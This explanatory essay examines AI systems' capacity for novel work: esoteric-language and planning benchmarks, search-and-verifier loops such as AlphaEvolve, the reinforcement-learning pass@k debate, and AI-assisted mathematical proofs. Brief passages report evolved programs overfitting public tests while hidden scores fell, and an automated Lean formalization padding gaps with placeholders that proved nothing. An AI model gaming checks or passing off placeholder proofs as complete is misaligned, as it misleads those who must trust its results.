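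IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), it is the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize confirmed the result. TecStudio doesn't name the harness used. If it was the provider's harness, the gain over the September score is only 0.1 percentage points.

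### Programming in languages that few people use

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for a field in which no company would bother to train its models. They chose five esoteric programming languages, invented mostly as jokes or intellectual challenges. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, each a single character, that act on a row of memory cells. The code `[->+<]` adds one cell to its neighbour by subtracting one from the first cell, moving right, adding one and moving back, until the first cell is zero. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Programs in Shakespeare look like the script of a play.

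All five languages can express any program that Python can. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received the documentation of the language. In some trials they also got three solved examples, or up to five attempts with error messages in between. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages they solved almost none:

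| Language | Public code collections on GitHub | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The best result was nine problems solved out of 80, or 11.2%. Models solved problems only in the easiest of four groups. Adding solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points, which might be chance. In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra describe, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. Examples seem to help more when a model can relate the new language to one it has learned.

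The models could solve the same problems in Python, so their difficulty was in expressing the algorithms in unfamiliar languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote programs that ran but gave wrong answers, for instance because they moved one memory cell too far. In the other three languages, most of its programs broke the language's rules and did not run.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the shortage of training data, but their figures don't fully fit that explanation. The models did best in Befunge-98, which is rarer than Brainfuck and Whitespace, and did better in Shakespeare, the rarest of all, than in Whitespace. The design of a language evidently matters too. These languages are deliberately awkward, and a good human programmer with only the documentation might also fail at the harder problems. Sharma and Chopra's main comparison has no human scores, so it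 can't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

The conditions were also strict. The models could not write a Python program to translate their solution into Brainfuck, as many programmers would. Each response was limited to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and if that included hidden reasoning, the limit may have cut some attempts short. Astra's results on the ARC games show how much such conditions can matter. Later models may also do better, since the newest of the five dates from March 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still below 1%. The result is still strong evidence that, in early 2026, models' skill at programming did not carry over to every new language for which they had the manual.

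### Stacking blocks under false names

In research on automated planning, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. One plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner that first clears A and puts it on B, because that achieves half of the goal, will have to take A off again before it can move B.

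Ordinary planning programs solve such problems by searching through possible actions, without training data. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University gave the same kinds of problems to language models and reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 produced correct plans about 12% of the time across several domains. The researchers also disguised the blocks problem by giving the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The problem was logically the same and the prompt gave all the rules, but the models' success rate fell almost to zero.

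The group repeated the test in 2024, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain blocks problems, and none reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of plain problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

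In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems from a planning competition as LAMA did. When the researchers replaced all the names in the problems with meaningless ones, every model did worse, but the drop was smaller than it had been for earlier models. LAMA is unaffected because it treats names as arbitrary labels.

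The disguise test is a good way to find out whether a model relies on what words usually mean. People would probably also do worse at "attacking" blocks than at picking them up, so a drop in performance alone doesn't prove that a model can't plan. The size of the drop is more informative. In 2023, disguising the wording made models fail almost completely, but by 2025 it caused only a moderate loss. Wording that never occurs in training text had therefore become a smaller obstacle, though it still reduced performance.

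### Plans that go through walls

Models that don't reason at length can still fail at simple planning problems. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, a map of two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid and asked for a route from one room to the other. With only the instructions and the map, the model never reached the goal, and 84% of its plans left the grid or went through a wall. Sampling five answers and taking the majority raised its success rate to 45%.

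Kumar and Cohen then used a checking program to find the first illegal step in each failed plan. They added a one-line correction to the prompt, such as a note that from square (3,4) one can go only north or south. After 60 training problems, the model reached the goal in 89% of new problems without the checker. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. When the prompt instead contained ten times as much text showing complete solved routes, the model succeeded only 9% of the time.

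Kumar and Cohen conclude that the model had the rules in its prompt but did not apply them consistently. Part of the gain could have a simpler explanation, because each correction describes the legal moves from one square of a 64-square grid, and corrections from 60 problems could supply a good part of the map in a form that is easier to read. The paper also reports improvements on mazes and block stacking. It reports that some learned corrections carry over to problems of a different size, which would be harder to explain that way. Under either explanation, the model could follow a route far better than its first attempts suggested.

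### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which seemed to show a hard limit on models that reason before answering. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they began to reason less, although they had not reached their limit on output length. They did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi.

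Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the test had caused part of the collapse. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, and each move takes several, so the full answer would not fit. Another puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried did well. But that program is in many textbooks, so their success is little evidence that they can plan in unfamiliar situations.

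Output limits don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the puzzles and let models give their answers in stages. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves. But they solved solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs. A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across the river, so those puzzles must have used a larger boat, which makes it enough to repeat a short routine.

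Long puzzles like these test accuracy at least as much as planning. A model that is 99% accurate on each move would get all 255 moves right only about 8% of the time. A person working without paper would probably make mistakes too. The Apple study found weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but we would expect small errors and a limit on output length to cause a sudden fall to zero even if the model had the right method.

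### Planning in the open world

All these tests have a definite goal and fixed rules, and a program can check whether the player has succeeded. In the blocks problems, the planner also starts with a complete list of possible actions. The ARC games are closer to real life because the player must discover the rules and the goal, but the same action in the same state always has the same effect. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world", and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

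Someone planning a new hospital has to decide what counts as a good one, and the people affected may disagree. Builders and suppliers react to the plan, some information is missing, and a serious mistake may not show up for years. The planner can't simply undo a step, as a player can in many of the ARC games. A model that learns an unfamiliar game in a few dozen actions has one of the abilities needed for this kind of planning, but its score doesn't show how it would choose between goals or act when experiments are expensive.

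The reports on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that progress on puzzles and progress on longer work do not always occur together. TecStudio reports that the model scored the same as its predecessor on an independent index of coding ability, and that users complained of repeated steps and odd questions during long tasks. OpenAI reports that the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. On another test, which requires finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts.

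## How can search and checking take a system beyond its data?

A model that usually fails at an unfamiliar problem can still be part of a system that solves it, provided something else can recognise a good answer. Ord argued that generative models easily produce things unlike their training data but struggle to tell which of them are good. A verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct or scores how good it is, can do that part of the work. The system then runs in a loop:

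1. A learned model proposes candidates, such as moves, answers or programs.
2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The system keeps the best candidates and drops the rest.
4. The model makes new candidates by varying the ones it kept, or the developers train the model on them so that similar proposals become more likely.

### Evolution works without foresight

Ord uses evolution to explain how such a loop can produce something that no single step was meant to produce. Three billion years ago, all life was single-celled, and nothing alive resembled an eye or a wing. Ord argues that evolution could specify bodies so unlike the existing ones because genes are a long text in four letters. Changing a few letters at random is easy, and the growing organism turns the altered text into an altered body.

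Most such changes are useless or harmful, so evolution also needs a way to select the good ones. The environment tests each new organism, and those that survive and reproduce pass on their changes. Later mutations add to those changes, so an organ like the eye can evolve without being planned.

Ord suspects that human invention often works in a similar way. An inventor may manage only one step in a new direction and not know whether it was a good one until customers try the product. In several of the AI systems below, computer programs play the role of genes. A small edit to a program's text can change its behaviour completely, and running the program shows whether the edit helped.

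### How much the loop saves

A system that checks many guesses can be right far more often than the model that makes them. Suppose each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the verifier never makes a mistake. The chance that 5,000 independent guesses all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the system has about a 99.3% chance of finding a right answer.

That method becomes impractical if a solution needs several unlikely things at once. Say a design needs ten changes, and the model has a 1/100 chance of proposing each one. Guessing all ten together succeeds on average once in 100^10 = 10^20 tries, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion tries per second. But if the verifier gives a higher score for each correct change, the system can keep that change and look for the next. Each change then takes about 100 tries, and all ten take about 1,000.

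The search needs fewer tries only because the score gives partial credit. If the score stays at zero until all ten changes are in place, the system can't identify which ones to keep, and it is back to 10^20 tries.

### From AlphaZero to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built three well-known systems of this kind:

| System | What the model learned | What the system searched | What checked the result |
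|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | To suggest moves and estimate who is winning | Sequences of moves | The rules of the game |
| FunSearch (2023) | To write code | Short Python functions | A scoring program |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | To write code | Whole code files | Scoring programs |

In AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and a search explores what could follow from the promising ones. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the results of the games, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, began with random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

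FunSearch left its language model unchanged and kept only the best programs. On the cap set problem in eight dimensions, it found 512 points with no three in a line, where the previous record was 496. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison in which FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples.

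AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications in the usual way and 49 with a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Each entry can itself be a grid, so the saving grows with size. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the work for an N × N grid at roughly N^2.792, while Strassen's method needs about N^2.807. For a grid with 16,384 rows, that is about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method needs.

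The language models found the 48-multiplication method indirectly. They started with a bare skeleton of a program and improved it until it could find such methods by gradual numerical adjustment. This took 15 successive changes, so it is a real example of the arithmetic above.

Georgiev and colleagues used the same approach on most of their 67 mathematical problems. Each candidate was a program that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model could start a search through millions of possibilities. The system matched the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. Searching among programs also adds an inductive bias toward regular, elegant objects, because short programs are more likely to generate these than messy ones.

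*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's review of the system's first year, describes applications outside mathematics. In one, the system improved a network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid. By the company's own account, the share of problems for which the network found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%.

Later systems need far fewer resources. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes ShinkaEvolve, which set records on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, achieved for a total of $28 with a single Python script that calls a language model once per round.

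### What the search actually changes

A higher score does not show whether a system produced a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with over 10,000 programs. The most common kind of edit only tuned a number in the program. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

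In the typical mathematical run, only six steps led from the starting program to the best one, and most of the other attempts produced nothing useful. Evolution is wasteful in the same way. Critics can fairly call much of this tuning and recombination, but a minority of the edits changed the program's basic approach and contributed a disproportionate share of the gains.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

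AlphaZero trains its model on what its search finds. Developers train language models in a similar way, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematical or programming problems. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already reach before.

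The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and researchers average this over many problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average is 2% for one attempt and 99% for 256 attempts. Now suppose that training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average for one attempt jumps to 45%, but the average for 256 attempts falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, yet it can solve fewer problems.

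In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The table shows one of their experiments, which tested a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from mathematical competitions.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
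|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts at a competition with 30 problems, a trained model solved 19, while its base model solved the same 19 and four others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's result. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved from another test, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

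Language models may differ from AlphaGo Zero because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go. A language model can only find rewards by staying close to what pretraining made likely, so it seldom tries anything else. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the weaker model could solve.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts the figures but disputes the conclusion. In its experiments, the model made eight attempts per problem during training. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise its pass@256. More training can still make the model's attempts less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In one experiment,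 continuing from the 5th pass through the training problems to the 20th raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A falling average could therefore hide new abilities. Chen and colleagues found that after training, a model solved some problems the base model had failed 256 times, though it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model with a 1 in 500 chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. In a more convincing test, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

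### From no successes to all of them

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks at which the base model fails completely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 project that reported gains on letter puzzles its base model did poorly on. Sun, Cao and colleagues then ran a more controlled test with puzzles based on an old video game, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by coloured patterns. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded on one family of these puzzles in 128 attempts, but it solved them all after reinforcement learning.

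Rewarding only complete solutions did not work because the model never produced one and so had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore started by giving credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model was able to find full solutions, so they switched to rewarding only those. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

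The test puzzles belonged to the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so the result shows that a model can learn a new skill, but not that it can use the skill elsewhere. When the task was writing simulations of bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder cases and new combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

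Results on combining skills are mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player must combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 as (5 + 7) × 3. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not seen in training, though some arrangements remained difficult. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five steps if they had first seen two-step examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, even though the models could do each step separately.

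The disagreement is partly about words. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts any base model would solve any problem that has a written answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that up to about 1,000 attempts is realistic. The boundary of a model's abilities then depends on how many attempts it is allowed, and a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt will usually look incapable after 256 attempts.

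*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows how improving old skills can produce what looks like a new one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but for someone who needs the answer, it hardly matters whether that counts as a new ability.

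### What the loop depends on

A reliable verifier is essential because small error rates add up over many tries. In the first calculation above, about five of the 5,000 guesses are right. A verifier that wrongly accepts just 1% of the bad guesses also lets through about 50 wrong answers, so only one in eleven accepted answers is right. Search also tends to find weaknesses in the score it uses, and scores learned from data are especially easy to exploit.

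Pelleriti and colleagues saw this when they took programs that had improved on the public test cases of programming contests and ran them on hidden cases. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden cases for at least 30% of the contests they tried. On one contest, one system's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a verifier. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied methods that reward a model for being confident or for giving the answer it gives most often. These methods strengthened whatever the model already preferred. Performance rose at first, then collapsed if training continued on a large set of problems. Self-verification, in which the model checks its own answers on problems where checking is easier than solving, held up better in early tests.

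People usually have to build the verifier, which can be hard. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours to set up a typical mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Many requirements became clear only after the system had produced a solution that met the stated requirements but was still wrong.

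The verifier must also give partial credit, unless the model succeeds often enough without it. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to a solution raise the score smoothly, and that it sometimes struggles when they don't. Many problems lack such a smooth score, because a proof with one false step may be worthless and a bridge that is almost strong enough still collapses.

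Finally, checking helps only if the model can propose ideas that lead toward the solution, which may be why new strategies remain so hard for the trained models in *OMEGA*. The variety of proposals can matter more than their quality. Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only the strongest language models than when it occasionally used cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper ones suggested different things.

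### Does this refute the argument or concede it?

In fields where a program can score the results, AlphaEvolve is strong evidence against the argument's conclusion that systems that learn from data cannot reliably produce new plans and designs, provided the search and the verifier count as part of the system. Its method with 48 multiplications was not in anyone's training data.

A critic can reply that this supports the critic's own case, because the learned model was wrong most of the time and the search made up for its errors. This fairly describes FunSearch, which used millions of samples. Budd and Scarfe take roughly this view of language models paired with an outside checker.

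However, the search would make no progress on most of these problems without the language model. Random edits to a program nearly always break it, while a language model's edits draw on the enormous amount of code it was trained on. Georgiev and colleagues found that a stronger model needed about half as many calls as a cheaper one on one simple problem. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never produced the most elaborate constructions.

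The reply is even weaker when developers train the model on what the search finds. Sun's model could solve none of its puzzles at first, but after this training it could write the solutions without a verifier. Such a model may still work only near its training data, but that data now includes the search's discoveries, so the original examples no longer set the limit.

People rely on tests too. An engineer who tries twenty wing shapes in a wind tunnel and keeps the best has designed a wing, even though the other nineteen were bad. The critics' reply matters more for plans that are hard to test. A city can't build 5,000 hospitals to find out which plan is best, whereas a computer can count the multiplications in a method almost instantly.

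## Have AI systems found mathematics and science that nobody knew?

AlphaEvolve depends on a program that can score every attempt. Most open problems in mathematics require a proof instead, and a partial proof has no obvious score. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had settled a famous problem of this kind without such a program. Mathematics is a good place to look for new knowledge from AI because experts can check whether a proof is correct and usually whether it is new.

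### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair contains two points.

Erdős got more from the grid by using a longer distance. A grid point has four others at distance 5 along its row and column, and eight more at an angle, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all of these into unit distances. Some distances work even better:

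| Square of the distance | Neighbours at that distance | Pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 25 | 12 | 6n |
| 325 | 24 | 12n |
| 1,105 | 32 | 16n |

In a bigger grid, points can have more neighbours at the same distance, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős's construction gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant and log log n is the logarithm of the logarithm of n. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows.

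OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The proof gave no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has refined it to show that δ can be 0.014. Nobody knows the true maximum, though a result from 1984 shows that it can't grow faster than n^(4/3).

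### How number theory produces the points

A point (a, b) can represent the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős's grid then consists of the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers for which a and b are whole numbers. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, meaning it is at distance 1 from zero.

Prime numbers supply such differences. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. Other primes that factor this way give more numbers with absolute value 1, and Erdős's construction in effect uses more and more of these primes. But larger primes require a larger grid, which almost cancels the gain.

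The new proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only the prime 101. Describing a Gaussian integer takes two whole numbers. In a larger system, built by adding further roots such as √5 and √13, describing a number may take 2f whole numbers, and 101 can split into f pairs of factors. If each pair allows k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. At least (k + 1)^f / h of these lead to different numbers with absolute value 1, where h, the class number, measures how far the system is from having unique prime factorisation.

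The next step is to take the numbers within a bounded region of the system and plot each one as a point in the plane. This gives about A^f points with about B^f partners each, where A and B stay the same as f grows. Ignoring a factor of two,

pairs ≈ A^f × B^f = n^(1+δ), with n = A^f and δ = log B / log A.

If B is greater than 1, δ is positive and the conjecture fails. The hard part is keeping A and B fixed, because in most sequences of growing number systems the numbers become too thinly spread. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich shows that there are infinite towers of number systems in which this doesn't happen.

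Nobody could have found this by drawing points and counting, because the factor n^δ grows so slowly. Even with Sawin's value for δ, it reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10^21 points. In the simplified version, δ is about 6 × 10^−38, and the number of points needed to reach 2 has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

### Who checked the proof

OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians. One of them, Daniel Litt, writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. He then wrote the companion paper with Alon and seven others, which gives a complete proof in a few pages. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people at OpenAI then improved the write-up with the company's coding tool. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, writes that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

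Checking the argument by computer was harder. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to rewrite it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the first, Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that proved nothing. The second succeeded, but only by assuming two deep theorems that mathematicians already accept. Confidence in the result therefore rests mainly on the people who read the argument, who include leading experts in the relevant number theory.

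### Was the idea new?

Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used combinations of prime factors in a similar way, for a different purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers of number systems in which infinitely many primes split. Others had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. According to the companion paper, the new ingredient is letting the number system grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

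Sawin explains why people missed this step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with some other fixed system. But every fixed system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He also thought of using growing systems, but he calls them "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

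The nine mathematicians disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Arul Shankar writes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a group with the same expertise had been asked to find a counterexample, it would have succeeded in about the time the nine spent studying the model's solution. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom was very surprised by the news, but less so when he learned that the construction was a natural, though difficult, extension of the old one.

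Gowers at first misunderstood the announcement and thought the model had proved the conjecture. When he found out that it had produced a counterexample, he felt relief, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding one by trying many things until it got lucky. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by something like

2^k + t,

where k is the length in bits of the shortest hints from which an expert could rebuild the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. One hint here would be to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin suggested, is to try ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that the 2010s breakthrough on a related problem about distinct distances would have needed a longer one.

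In Boden's terms, the proof combines known ideas and explores a known space. Whether it also goes beyond the data depends on which data one means. Erdős's construction kept the number system fixed, so by varying it the model took the geometry problem in a new direction, much like Ord's hyperpolation. But researchers on codes and sphere packing had already varied the number system, so within mathematics as a whole the model brought a method from one field to another.

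The model's search for a counterexample is stronger evidence against the view that such models only return what is typical of their data. Most experts believed the conjecture, and Erdős said repeatedly that it was true, so a model that followed the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it. Shankar read the model's chain of thought and found that the model spent most of it trying to construct a counterexample. The model tried ideas from many areas and dropped them quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

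### A second model reaches the same idea

Google researchers later gave the problem to an older model. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe a system in which many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro propose strategies, criticize each other's proposals and combine the ones that hold up. The system had no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that used towers of number systems and aimed for a bound of the form n^(1+ε). Lin and colleagues say the system arrived independently at the central structure of OpenAI's solution.

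Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data probably did not contain the proof. The model was available by March 2026, two months before OpenAI's announcement, so the proof could have been in its training data only if Google later updated the model without changing its name. The earlier papers on towers and splitting primes may well have been in the data, and they may have been in the training data for OpenAI's model too.

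The people who run a test can also leak information to the model. The researchers knew that the conjecture was false, and even a prompt that only asked for a counterexample would have revealed Gowers's first hint. They also knew what a good strategy would look like, which could have affected which run they reported. Even so, the draft suggests that the idea was not a fluke of one company's model. It also supports Wood's view that anyone with the right knowledge who looked seriously for the counterexample could have found it.

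### From geometry to the Riemann hypothesis

Larger claims followed within six months. They differ widely in how thoroughly anyone has checked them and how much a person contributed.

| Date (2026) | Claim | Source of the claim | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | The unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians confirmed it |
| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | Levent Alpöge, with Claude Fable 5 | The example is explicit, so algebra software can test it |
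| 8 September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | OpenAI agents | A Lean proof exists but differs from the written one |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on many problems | OpenAI model | Many have Lean proofs, the rest may contain errors |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis | OpenAI model | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, with Claude | Several independent programs accepted the Lean proof |

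The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, formulas that use only addition and multiplication. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a reverse of the same kind, from (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The conjecture says that such a reverse exists whenever the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. A program can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found his counterexample with Claude.

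The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether these equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem together and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. A model then took another 17 hours to formalize the result in Lean.

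Mathematicians think the proof is technically correct but have learned little from it so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper do not contain the same argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

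The novelty of the Navier–Stokes result is also in dispute. Experts had expected this to be the next major problem to be solved, and people were already close to a solution. OpenAI has said it began work after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Knowing that a problem has become solvable is a useful hint, much like Gowers's first one. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted at the time that nobody outside the team had yet checked it.

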